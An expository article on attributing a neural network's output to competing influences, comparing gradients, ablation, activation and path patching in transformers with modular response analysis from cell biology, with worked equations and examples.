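# Attributing a neural network's output to competing influences by measuring responses to perturbations

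## What is measured when several influences act on one output

Attribution means finding which parts of an input, or which internal parts of a trained model, are responsible for an output. One family of methods does this by changing one part, running the model again and recording how the output changes. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) see the advantage of these methods as the clear meaning of their results from the outset. Attribution becomes harder when several parts affect the same output at once. Biologists faced this problem with networks inside living cells, and one of their solutions was modular response analysis, which calculates the direct effects between parts from the response of the whole network.

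Suppose someone gives a language model a document with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris", which it could have taken from either the document or its training. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four language models questions of this sort while varying the document, and instructed them to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their stored knowledge. When the document named Tokyo as the capital, the expected answer was "Tokyo". When it held only a sentence about melting snow, the expected answer was "Paris". In nearly all conditions, 92% to 100% of runs went as expected, so either source can determine the answer in these models. But if the snow sentence replaces the Paris sentence, the answer stays "Paris", so the swap doesn't show which source determined the original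 answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) examines a more difficult variant, in which the document was itself part of the training data, so a model might recall a passage that is also in its prompt.

Asking the model which influence determined its answer does not settle the question. When Afendulev and colleagues asked, the reply depended on internal state left over from producing the answer, since deleting the document after the model had answered never changed the reply. They do not claim that such replies are accurate in general. Finding a trace of an influence inside the model is not enough either. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple, in either an authoritative or a doubtful wording. For questions about states and countries, they could use the model's internal values to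 distinguish the two wordings almost without error, yet editing those values at any single layer had little effect on which source the model followed. For questions about colours, exchanging such values at eight layers did shift the choice. Because a signal can be present in a model and have little effect on the output, researchers have reason to intervene on internal values as well as read them.

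The *output metric* is the single number whose causes an investigator wants to know, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Tokyo". An *influence* is an input or an internal part of the model that can change this number, such as the document, one word of it, or a component that helps to retrieve the stored fact. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one influence, small or large. The network has to compute with some value, so removing an influence always means replacing it with something else. This replacement is the *reference state*. It may be zero, an average, or the value from another input. Fong and colleagues, who work with images, blur the region they want to remove.

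The *total response* is the change in the output metric when everything else can change in response to the perturbation. The *direct response* is the change when the investigator holds all other influences fixed. In the France example, a document may also alter how strongly the model relies on its stored knowledge. Only the total response to removing the document includes that side effect.

### The parts of a transformer

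Most current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this design as a running sum. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream* at its position, and every layer adds something to it. An *attention head* gathers information from the streams at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current one, with weights that depend on the content. An *MLP layer*, also known as a feed-forward layer, takes the stream at one position, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back. At the end a fixed matrix W converts the stream at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function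 turns these scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalization,

logits = (token vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W

Each component therefore adds its own amount to the score for "Paris". It can also affect the score indirectly, because later components take its output as part of their input.

The sum also bears on the choice of output metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between two logits to a probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The choice of metric can also change which part of the input looks important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda report that the last token of a sentence's subject has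 a stronger effect in GPT-2 XL when measured by probability than by logit difference. But logit difference can rise merely because a perturbation lowered the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

### Gradient, ablation and patching

Write m for the output metric, x for the present input and u for the influence under study. Three measurements recur throughout the literature.

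The *gradient* is the slope of the output metric at the present value of u:

∂m/∂u

The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, per unit of change. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every influence at once. Text needs an extra step because tokens can't change by small amounts. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to differentiate with respect to the token's vector and reduce the resulting vector of slopes to one number, such as its norm. The norm has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports "Paris" from one that counts against it.

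*Ablation* replaces u by a value r that carries no information about the present input, and reruns whatever depends on it:

m(x) − m(x; u ← r)

The arrow means "overwritten by". The simplest choice for r is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an internal value. With either choice, ablation removes all the information the value carries at once. For example, when a model reads "The Colosseum is in", an internal value may carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. The output may get worse because of the loss of any of these.

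*Activation patching* is more selective, because the replacement comes from a second, contrasting input x′:

m(x) − m(x; u ← u(x′))

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the investigator first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The investigator then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the output of one MLP layer with the saved output and lets the model recompute everything after that point. The investigator compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unmodified Colosseum run, and repeats the procedure for each component of interest. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the component helps identify the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead locate components that handle language. The procedure doesn't detect components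 that treat both prompts alike, even if the model needs them to produce its answer.

Patching can run in either direction. *Noising* inserts values from the altered prompt into the normal run to test whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. *Denoising* inserts values from the normal prompt into the altered run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

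The procedure is not confined to text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a transformer that classifies pictures of sounds, replacing the output of each feed-forward module in turn to find the ones behind the label "vacuum cleaner". Each replacement costs a run of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons, one run each, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. That expense is the motive for attribution patching, which estimates all the patching results from a gradient. (Kramár and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from the formula above and then drop the sign, so their scores show the size of an effect and not its direction.)

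### Sensitivity and contribution

These measurements can disagree about which influence comes first even when the model is trivial and nobody has made a mistake. Take

y = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5

so that y = 8. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, which puts a first. Setting each to zero in turn lowers y by 3 for a and by 5 for b, which puts b first. The gradient measures *sensitivity*, what a small change would do. Ablation measures *contribution*, what the present value supplies compared with the reference state. For any linear model, an influence with weight w, value v and reference value r has sensitivity w and contribution w(v − r).

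Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with money. Two investments grow into a capital of 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the multipliers and choose the second. Someone who has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the resulting $115,000 came from, should credit $105,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. (The printed text gives $1,000 for the last figure, which does not fit its own total.)

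Contribution is usually the right quantity for explaining what drove a particular output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects plain gradients for this because, in a regression test, they gave three inputs with linear effects a score of about one throughout, regardless of how much each contributed to the prediction. Sensitivity is the right quantity for finding out how to change the output, for example by altering an image as little as possible. Papers use "local" and "global" for these quantities in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the bare coefficient global and the coefficient times the input local.

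Contribution has no value until someone picks a reference state. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that turning a feature off means giving it a baseline value, and that this need not be zero. The consequences show up in the same small equation:

| Measurement on y = 3a + b, at a = 1, b = 5 | Result for a | Result for b | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | a |
| Ablation, reference 0 for both | 3 | 5 | b |
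| Ablation, reference 0 for a and 4 for b | 3 | 1 | a |
| Patching from an input with a = 3, b = 5 | −6 | 0 | a |

If b is nearly always about 4, a value of 5 is hardly unusual, and the third row fairly describes what distinguishes this case. The zero in the last row means only that b has the same value in both inputs, so b can still be important.

Now suppose that b depends on a, with b = 4a + 1, which still gives b = 5 when a = 1. Setting a to zero then reduces both b and y to 1. The total response is 7, while the direct response, with b held at 5, is still 3. The influence of a is therefore larger than that of b when measured by total response (7 to 5), but smaller when measured by direct response (3 to 5). The total responses sum to 12, more than the original output of 8, because the part of a's effect that passes through b counts twice. Activation patching as described above measures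 total responses, since the model recomputes everything after the patched point.

### When the responses identify the driver

Investigators can always measure a response, but whether it tells them which influence was driving the output depends on conditions that papers seldom state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, read ten papers on the internals of neural networks. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them in part. The ten papers were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common this is, and a follow-up on thirty worked from titles and abstracts, which are a poor guide to the full texts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an intervention by itself supports the claim that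 editing a part of the network changes the output on the tested prompts, but not the further claim that the part is *the* mechanism.

For the inference from responses to driver, four conditions matter most.

A perturbation can affect more than its target, because a replacement value can have effects that the original value never had. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a result by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an internal value changed a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that was dormant in the undisturbed model, rather than the pathway that carried the feature under study.

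Using a small perturbation to predict the effect of a large one requires that effects be linear, or that the investigator know how far they depart from linearity. For example, a model choosing between two answers with a logit difference of 10 is more than 99.99% sure of its choice. The probability curve is so flat there that extrapolating from its slope gives a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points if the whole difference disappears, but the real fall is 50 points. Kramár and colleagues found the same flatness inside attention heads, where it caused attribution patching to miss important components.

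**Separate effects add up to the joint effect.** This condition fails in the France example. If only the document is deleted, the answer is still "Paris", and if only the stored fact is removed, the answer may well be "Paris" again. Removing one source at a time would then score both at or near zero, although removing both would lose the answer. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an *interaction*. Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores from ablation and from the four gradient-based methods they study match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only where the model behaves linearly. Shapley values, which average an influence's effect over all the groups it could join, are one way to divide up the interaction. Effects can also fail to add up because other components make up for a disabled one, which is called *compensation*.

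The method assumes that the response has settled by the time it is measured. In a living cell, a disturbance to one protein takes time to spread, so an early reading catches only part of the reaction. A single pass through a transformer avoids this problem because the computation runs through the layers once, without loops, and is then complete. But a model writing a long answer feeds each new token back into its own input, so a perturbation can keep changing what follows for as long as the text continues. The variables may never reach a *steady state*, where they stop changing and the settled response can be measured.

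## Recovering direct influences from total responses

Investigators can easily measure a direct response if they can hold every other influence fixed. This is rarely possible in a living cell, so biologists calculate the direct responses from the total ones. The calculation grew out of an older theory of metabolism, which was used to find which step controls a known pathway.

### Metabolic control analysis

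In a metabolic pathway, a series of enzymes turns one substance into another, step by step. The *flux* is the rate at which material passes through the pathway at steady state. *Metabolic control analysis* expresses each enzyme's hold on the flux as a *control coefficient*,

C_i = (e_i / J) × (∂J / ∂e_i)

where J is the flux and e_i is the amount of enzyme i. If C_i is 0.3, adding 1% more of the enzyme raises the flux by about 0.3% once the pathway has settled again. A control coefficient is therefore a total response to a small perturbation, with both changes expressed as fractions.

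Take a pathway of two steps with one intermediate substance, whose concentration is S. Let the rates of the two steps be

v1 = e1(3 − S) and v2 = e2 S

so that the first step slows down as the intermediate builds up. At steady state the two rates are equal, which gives a flux of J = 3e1e2/(e1 + e2). With e1 = 2 and e2 = 1 the flux is 2, and the control coefficients are 1/3 and 2/3. The scarcer enzyme has more control, but neither is the sole bottleneck.

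These coefficients add to one. The *summation theorem*, which Kacser and Burns and the group of Heinrich and Rapoport found independently around 1970, extends this to pathways of any length. The theorem holds because raising the amount of every enzyme by 1% makes every step run 1% faster at the old concentrations. Production and consumption of each intermediate still balance, so the concentrations don't change and the flux rises by 1%. For small changes, the effect of raising all the enzymes together is the sum of the separate effects, so the coefficients must add to one.

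The proof assumes that the pathway is at steady state, with constant concentrations of the substances at its two ends. It also assumes that the rate of each step is proportional to the amount of its own enzyme, and that an enzyme affects other steps only through the concentrations of the intermediates. The sum has to include every step, and the changes have to be small. Ablation violates the last condition. Removing either enzyme from the two-step pathway stops the flux, so each ablation on its own accounts for 100% of it.

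Even when such coefficients add to one, they need not be shares. In bacteria, proteins called sigma factors compete for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that reads genes, and each sigma factor directs it to different genes. De Vos, Bruggeman and colleagues (2011), in *How Molecular Competition Influences Fluxes in Gene Expression Networks*, used published molecule counts for *E. coli* to calculate how the flux through each of three sigma factors responds to the total amounts of polymerase and of the three factors. These response coefficients have the same fractional scaling, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the molecules bind to one another. For the factor σ28, the coefficient is 2.3 for polymerase, 0.67 for σ28 itself, −0.18 for one competitor and −1.8 for the other. Values above one or below zero can't be shares of a flux, yet the four still add to about one, because nearly all the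 polymerase is in use and multiplying all four amounts by the same factor multiplies every flux by it.

Whether scaled sensitivities add to one depends on this kind of proportional scaling, in biology or any other field. For y = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 5, the example from the previous section, they are 3/8 and 5/8. For y = ab they are 1 and 1, a total of two. Nothing generally makes a trained network's output metric double when every influence doubles, so we should not expect its scaled sensitivities to add to one.

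### From the steady state to a set of equations

Metabolic control analysis starts from a known set of reactions, but in signalling and gene networks, biologists are trying to find the connections. Kholodenko, Kiyatkin and colleagues (2002) proposed modular response analysis to do this in *Untangling the wires*. The method divides the network into *modules*, each a single protein or gene, or a group that performs a task together. One measured number, the module's activity, represents everything inside it.

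Write x_i for the activity of module i and p for the quantities that an experimenter can alter, such as the rate at which the cell makes a protein. Each activity changes at a rate that depends on the other activities and on p:

dx_i/dt = f_i(x, p)

The experimenter doesn't need to know the functions f_i. They only have to be smooth, and the network has to settle, so that f_i(x, p) = 0 both before a perturbation and after it. Now change one quantity p_k slightly and wait. Since f_i was zero before and is zero again, its total change is zero, and to first order

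Σ_j (∂f_i/∂x_j) Δx_j + (∂f_i/∂p_k) Δp_k = 0

If p_k does not act directly on module i, the last term vanishes. Taking the term for x_i to the other side and dividing by its coefficient leaves

Δx_i = Σ_j r_ij Δx_j (for all j other than i), where r_ij = −(∂f_i/∂x_j) / (∂f_i/∂x_i)

For a single output y this becomes

R_yk = Σ_j r_yj R_jk

Here R_jk is the measured total response of influence j to perturbation k. The unknown r_yj is the direct response of y to influence j, meaning how far y moves per unit of x_j when the other influences stay fixed and y itself is free to settle. Most papers work with fractional changes, which multiplies each r_yj by x_j/y and leaves the argument as it was. Jimenez-Dominguez, Ravel and colleagues (2021), in *An R package for generic modular response analysis*, give the derivation in this form. They also solve for a whole network at once. If each perturbation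 acts directly on one module only, and R is the square table of all total responses, then

r = −[diag(R⁻¹)]⁻¹ R⁻¹

with every r_ii set to −1 by convention. The convention is necessary because steady-state data carry no information about speed. If f_i were ten times as large, module i would settle ten times as fast (other things being equal) but at the same values. Versions of the method that use measurements over time can recover the missing scale.

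### A worked case

Suppose two influences, x1 and x2, act on an output y and on each other. An experimenter perturbs each influence in turn and records the changes in x1, x2 and y.

| | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing influence 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Perturbing influence 2 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

From the last column alone, influence 2 seems to matter about 1.4 times as much as influence 1. Writing r1 and r2 for the direct strengths, the two experiments give

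0.675 = 1.25 r1 + 0.5 r2

0.9375 = 0.625 r1 + 1.25 r2

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes r1 and leaves r2 = 0.6. Putting this back into the first equation gives r1 = 0.3. The second direct strength is therefore twice the first.

The raw responses understate the difference because each influence also changes the other. In this example, a change in x1 changes x2 by 0.4 times as much, and a change in x2 changes x1 by 0.5 times as much. When influence 1 is perturbed, y changes by 0.675, of which 0.375 comes directly from x1 and 0.3 comes through x2. Dividing each output response by the change in the perturbed influence doesn't correct this, since both changes are 1.25 and the ratio stays at 1.4.

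Raw responses also depend on the strength of each perturbation. If perturbation 1 had been twice as strong, its row would be 2.5, 1 and 1.35, and influence 1 would have ranked above influence 2. The equations would still have the same solution, because the strength of a perturbation multiplies both sides, and the experimenter doesn't need to know that strength to solve them.

r1 and r2 are sensitivities, not contributions, as defined in the previous section. If x1 is 6 units above its reference state and x2 is 1 unit above its own, influence 1 directly contributes more to y (1.8 versus 0.6), even though its direct strength is lower.

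### What the experimenter has to measure

Each perturbation gives one equation for y, with one unknown for each influence, so finding n direct strengths takes n perturbations. The perturbations must also be independent, meaning that no perturbation's pattern of effects on the influences can be a combination of the others' patterns. For example, repeating perturbation 1 at double strength would only double the first equation.

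A perturbation can have more than one target. Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues (2019) state in *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* that a network of N modules, including the output, requires N − 1 independent perturbations. Together these must reach every module except the output, and none may act directly on the output. If these conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on which perturbations the experimenter picks.

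Recovering the direct strengths requires measuring how the influences themselves respond, because those responses are the coefficients in the equations. An experimenter who recorded only y would have 0.675 and 0.9375 but no way to divide them between the two routes. Leaving out one influence is a harder mistake to notice, because the calculation still gives an answer. An experimenter who didn't know about x2 and measured only x1 and y would think one perturbation was enough, and would calculate the direct strength of influence 1 as 0.675/1.25 = 0.54. That figure is the true 0.3 plus the 0.24 that travels through x2, so a response is direct only relative to the set of influences measured.

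*Untangling the signalling wires* (Kholodenko, 2007) describes an example in rat cells, where the proteins RAF, MEK and ERK pass a signal along in that order. Two growth factors both activate this chain, but one makes the cells multiply and the other makes them turn into nerve-like cells. Santos and colleagues reduced each protein in turn and calculated the direct responses. They recovered the known connections from RAF to MEK and from MEK to ERK, and also found feedback from ERK to RAF that was negative under the first growth factor and strongly positive under the second. They then activated another protein, PKC, which turned the negative feedback positive, and the cells stopped multiplying and became nerve-like. Blocking PKC had the opposite effect on cells that had received the second growth factor.

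This is better support than the fit of the equations alone, since changing the inferred connection changed what the cells did. But the positive feedback involves PKC, which was not among the three measured modules, so the connection from ERK to RAF runs at least partly through a protein outside the model. Kholodenko warns that connections inferred by this method need not be physically direct, and that the steps behind these two feedbacks were still unknown.

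The measured quantity must also track the influence it represents. *Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development in Caenorhabditis* deals with mutations that weaken a protein without reducing its amount. Counting molecules wouldn't detect such a perturbation at its source, so the researchers had to adapt the method.

### Measurement noise

The equations can have a unique solution and still be useless in practice. Keep the direct strengths at 0.3 and 0.6, but suppose that the two influences are so tightly coupled that each perturbation moves both by nearly the same amount:

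| | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing influence 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Perturbing influence 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.885 |

With exact data, the solution is still 0.3 and 0.6. If the first reading of y is too high by 0.02, an error of about 2%, the solution becomes 0.505 and 0.405, which reverses the order of the influences. In the earlier example, the same error of 0.02 would have given 0.32 and 0.59.

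The difference comes from the determinant, which the solution divides by. For two perturbations, it is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal entries. It is 1.25 in the first example and 0.0975 in the second, and it would be zero if the perturbations had exactly parallel effects. The sum of the two strengths hardly changes (0.91 instead of 0.9). Nearly parallel perturbations give a good estimate of the influences' combined effect but a poor estimate of each one's share.

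Real data have errors in every entry, including those that make up the determinant. In *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods on Modular Response Analysis*, Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018) simulated the effect of such errors on two networks of three proteins: the RAF, MEK and ERK chain, which responds almost linearly, and a strongly nonlinear network around the tumour suppressor p53. They added realistic noise to the simulated measurements 10,000 times and calculated the direct responses each time. The total responses were about as noisy as the measurements. The middle half of the direct-response estimates was no more spread out, but the tails were much heavier, so far more estimates were wildly wrong, and a researcher with a single experiment cannot tell whether its result is one of them.

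Stronger perturbations were the most effective remedy. Thomaseth and colleagues compared cutting each protein by 80%, 50% or 25% with raising it by 50%. The 80% cut gave the narrowest spread of estimates, while the 25% cut and the increase did much worse. This is a little surprising, because the derivation assumes small changes. In the p53 network the large perturbations shifted the typical estimate away from the truth, but the researchers still prefer them, arguing that small perturbations carry a greater risk of getting a connection wrong altogether. Going from one replicate to three reduced the scatter considerably, and going to six added little. Adding replicates did not remove the systematic error that comes from treating a large change as a small one.

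Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023), in *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, found the same trade-off in a simulated network of six kinases. Without noise, 50% changes were large enough to produce estimates clearly different from zero for connections that don't exist. With noise of up to 1% of the average concentration, 1% perturbations gave enormous errors. They chose 50% increases as a compromise.

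Borg and colleagues mainly propose making more perturbations than there are unknowns and fitting all the equations together by regression. Extra perturbations of the same module, at other strengths or by other means, help average out the noise, and any connection known to be absent reduces the number of unknowns. This method was competitive on benchmark networks of 10 to 100 nodes, whereas solving the standard equations already had problems at 10. They also report good results for up to 1,000 nodes, but they generated the responses for those networks from the method's own linear equations and then added noise, so those results test how well regression handles noise but not nonlinearity.

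The two groups disagree about regression. Thomaseth and colleagues found that averaging the replicates worked at least as well as regression. Borg and colleagues reply that the earlier study fitted each replicate separately, but that paper describes a single estimate from all the replicates, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

### Tests on large gene networks

Most applications of the method involve fewer than ten modules. Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge (2022), in *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems*, tried it on networks of up to 2,000 genes. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size. A network of 61 genes has 3,660 possible direct responses, and one of 938 genes has nearly 880,000.

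They compared the method with three algorithms based on *mutual information* (CLR, MRNET and ARACNE). Mutual information measures how much the level of one gene reveals about the level of another across many samples. It can pick up nonlinear relationships, but it has no direction or sign and doesn't take into account which gene the experimenter perturbed. They also tested a pruned version of modular response analysis that uses a step from CLR to rescale each direct response relative to the others in its row and column of the table, so that a gene with large values everywhere doesn't dominate the ranking. They took the same share of top-scoring connections from every algorithm, such as the top 10%, and counted how many were in a reference network.

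| Data | Genes | Perturbation | Plain method | Pruned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated networks | 100 to 2,000 | Simulated, one gene at a time | About equal to the mutual-information algorithms | Better than all others |
| One human cell line under 11 conditions | 61 | Complete knockout | Not significantly behind the pruned version | Better than the mutual-information algorithms |
| Nine human cell lines | 815 to 938 | Partial knockdown | Well ahead of CLR and MRNET | Better than plain, about equal to ARACNE |
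| Five human cell lines | 343 to 359 | Complete knockout | Ahead, by a smaller margin | Ahead, by a smaller margin |

In the table, the true connections are known only for the simulated networks, where the plain method did no better than mutual information. The advantage came from the rescaling step, which doesn't follow from the derivation. For the cell lines, the reference was STRING, a database of known and suspected links between proteins. Mekedem and colleagues describe it as noisy and incomplete, and it has one network for all cell types, although the aim was to find how the cell lines differ. On the largest data sets, the algorithms hardly differed in accuracy or precision.

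The scoring also ignored the direction and sign of each influence, which the method is meant to recover. STRING and mutual information have neither, so the team kept only the larger of the two values for each pair of genes and dropped its sign. A result with every direction reversed and every activation labelled as an inhibition would still have received a perfect score. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that systematic perturbations help identify which genes are linked, at least after rescaling. It does not test whether the calculated strengths are correct.

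The advantage over mutual information was largest with partial knockdowns. Mekedem and colleagues suggest that complete knockouts may push a cell outside the range where the linear equations hold. This fits the simulations, in which 80% cuts did well. But the knockdown data also covered many more genes and came from different experiments, so perturbation strength is only one possible reason for the larger advantage.

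### Perturbations that reach the output directly

The derivation drops a term on the assumption that the perturbation does not act directly on the output. Biologists call this the insulation of modules from one another. If the perturbation moves the output directly by an amount d while moving influence j by R, and j is the only influence, the calculation returns

r + d/R

instead of r. With a true strength of −0.2, a change in the influence of 1 and a direct effect of 0.5, the answer comes out as +0.3. No amount of careful measurement would correct it.

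Lill and colleagues analyse a case in which this happened. Prabakaran and colleagues had studied MEK and ERK in a test tube, with purified proteins, and in a mathematical model. MEK activates ERK by attaching a phosphate group to it, with no regulatory signal in the other direction. The calculation gave an activating influence of ERK on MEK when Prabakaran and colleagues altered the total amount of ERK, but an inhibiting one when they altered the amount of PTP, an enzyme that deactivates ERK.

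The explanation is that active MEK has to stay bound to ERK for a while to activate it, and in the model MEK can't be switched off during that time. Adding ERK puts more MEK in this protected state, so active MEK and active ERK rise together. This looks like activation, but the positive connection is an error because the added ERK acted on both modules at once. Adding PTP affects MEK only through the ERK module. Active ERK falls, which leaves more inactive ERK to bind MEK, so active MEK rises and the connection comes out negative. This negative connection is real in the sense that ERK does keep MEK bound.

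According to Lill and colleagues, any two perturbations that respect the insulation condition recover the correct network here. Changing the amount of PTP satisfies this condition, as does changing the rate of a reaction that belongs to only one module. Where such perturbations are unavailable, they propose also measuring the bound pairs of proteins and redefining each module's activity as a weighted sum of its free and bound forms. They say this solution applies to a range of signalling pathways, but not all.

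Edits to a prompt can also break insulation. Suppose an investigator adds a sentence naming Tokyo to change how strongly a language model relies on a document. The word's presence may also raise the score for "Tokyo" through a route outside the measured influences.

An extra perturbation can serve as a check on the assumptions, because all valid perturbations must give the same direct strengths. In the worked case, any further perturbation that moves x1 and x2 by 1 each must move y by 0.9. If y moves by 1.2 instead, either the perturbation reaches y directly, an influence is missing from the list, the responses are not linear, or the measurements are too noisy. A single extra perturbation can't show which of these is the cause, but without one, the two equations fit their two unknowns perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold.

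## Separating direct from indirect influence inside a trained network

A trained network runs as a program, so an investigator can read any internal value, overwrite it and hold others fixed. This lets the investigator measure the direct response, which a biologist has to solve for. In the earlier example of y = 3a + b with b = 4a + 1, changing a while holding b fixed gives the direct response of 3.

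*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) describes a network as a *structural causal model*, a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes by a function. The neurons in one layer are the direct causes of the neurons in the next, and no influence runs backwards. Recurrent networks feed their internal state back into themselves, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues first unfold them into one copy per time step. The connections in a trained network are already known, whereas biologists often have to discover which connections exist. The open question is which connections matter for a given output.

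### Path patching

Activation patching measures total responses, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced *path patching* in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to isolate one route. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The output metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averages 3.56 over sentences of this kind. The contrasting input has the same structure but three unrelated names, so it has no single right answer.

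To measure how one head (the sender) affects another part of the model (the receiver), the investigator takes these steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the internal values.
2. Set the sender to its value from the contrasting sentence, and hold every other head at its value from the original sentence.
3. Run the model on the original sentence under these conditions, recomputing the MLP layers and layer normalizations, and save the value that the receiver would take.
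4. Run the model on the original sentence again, changing only the receiver to the saved value and letting everything after it react.

The change in the output metric measures the importance of the route from sender to receiver. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, this change is the sender's direct effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues averaged this over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. The three heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

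Wang and colleagues next made the name movers the receivers. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can read, and the match determines how much of each position's *value* it copies. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four earlier heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John". Activation patching could have shown that these four heads affect the answer, but not that they work by redirecting other heads. The researchers assembled a circuit of 26 heads by working backwards in this way.

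In these experiments, "direct" means "not through another attention head". The MLP layers were not held fixed, so the direct effect includes any influence that passes through them. That influence could be substantial. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one of the MLP layers after the first, but not when they removed all of them. As with the proteins in the previous section, an effect is direct only relative to the parts held fixed.

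Path patching is also slow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and an earlier head can act on a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) propose a method that needs one forward pass and no intervention. It divides the answer's score among the components that add to it, then divides each component's share among the earlier components that helped to select what it wrote, and continues back to the input words. On GPT-2 small, the method recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Chen and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues as the known answer. However, the shares depend on the rules for dividing credit, and Chen and colleagues compare six versions of these rules. Agreement on one well-studied task therefore doesn't show that the shares match measured effects elsewhere.

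### Effects that do not add up

Suppose that a acts on y both directly and through b, so that y = f(a, b) and b = g(a). When a moves from a₀ to a₁, there are three effects to distinguish:

total effect = f(a₁, g(a₁)) − f(a₀, g(a₀))

natural direct effect = f(a₁, g(a₀)) − f(a₀, g(a₀))

natural indirect effect = f(a₀, g(a₁)) − f(a₀, g(a₀))

The natural direct effect is the change in the output when a changes but b is held at its old value. The natural indirect effect is the change in the output when a is held at its old value but b is given the value it would have taken after the change in a. "Natural" means that b has a value it would take under one of the two settings of a, rather than one the investigator picks.

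In the linear example, the direct effect of 3 and the indirect effect of 4 add up to the total effect of 7. This fails when the two routes multiply. If y = ab with b = a, moving a from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1. But the direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0, because in each case the other factor is still zero. Moving a from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1, and the direct and indirect effects are also −1 each, so they add up to twice the total.

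The missing amount is the interaction:

f(a₁, g(a₁)) − f(a₁, g(a₀)) − f(a₀, g(a₁)) + f(a₀, g(a₀))

This is 1 for the move from 0 to 1. Subtracting the direct effect from the total therefore gives the indirect effect plus the interaction. Such products occur in transformers because an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the values it reads, and an earlier component can change both.

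The problem disappears for very small changes because, by the chain rule, the total slope is the direct slope plus the indirect slope. In the example both slopes equal a, so adding up the small changes as a goes from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 for each route. *Integrated gradients*, a widely used attribution method, relies on the same idea. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the current one, then multiplies each influence's average gradient by the change in that influence. The scores then add up to the change in the output.

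Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this way of dividing an interaction misleading, because the same value of a can receive very different attributions. For y = ab with a reference of 2 for both inputs, a = 3 receives about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to y in the first case and 100 in the second, so the difference is a property of the function. Their own measure averages over the values of the other inputs, so it describes the typical effect of a rather than its effect on this particular output.

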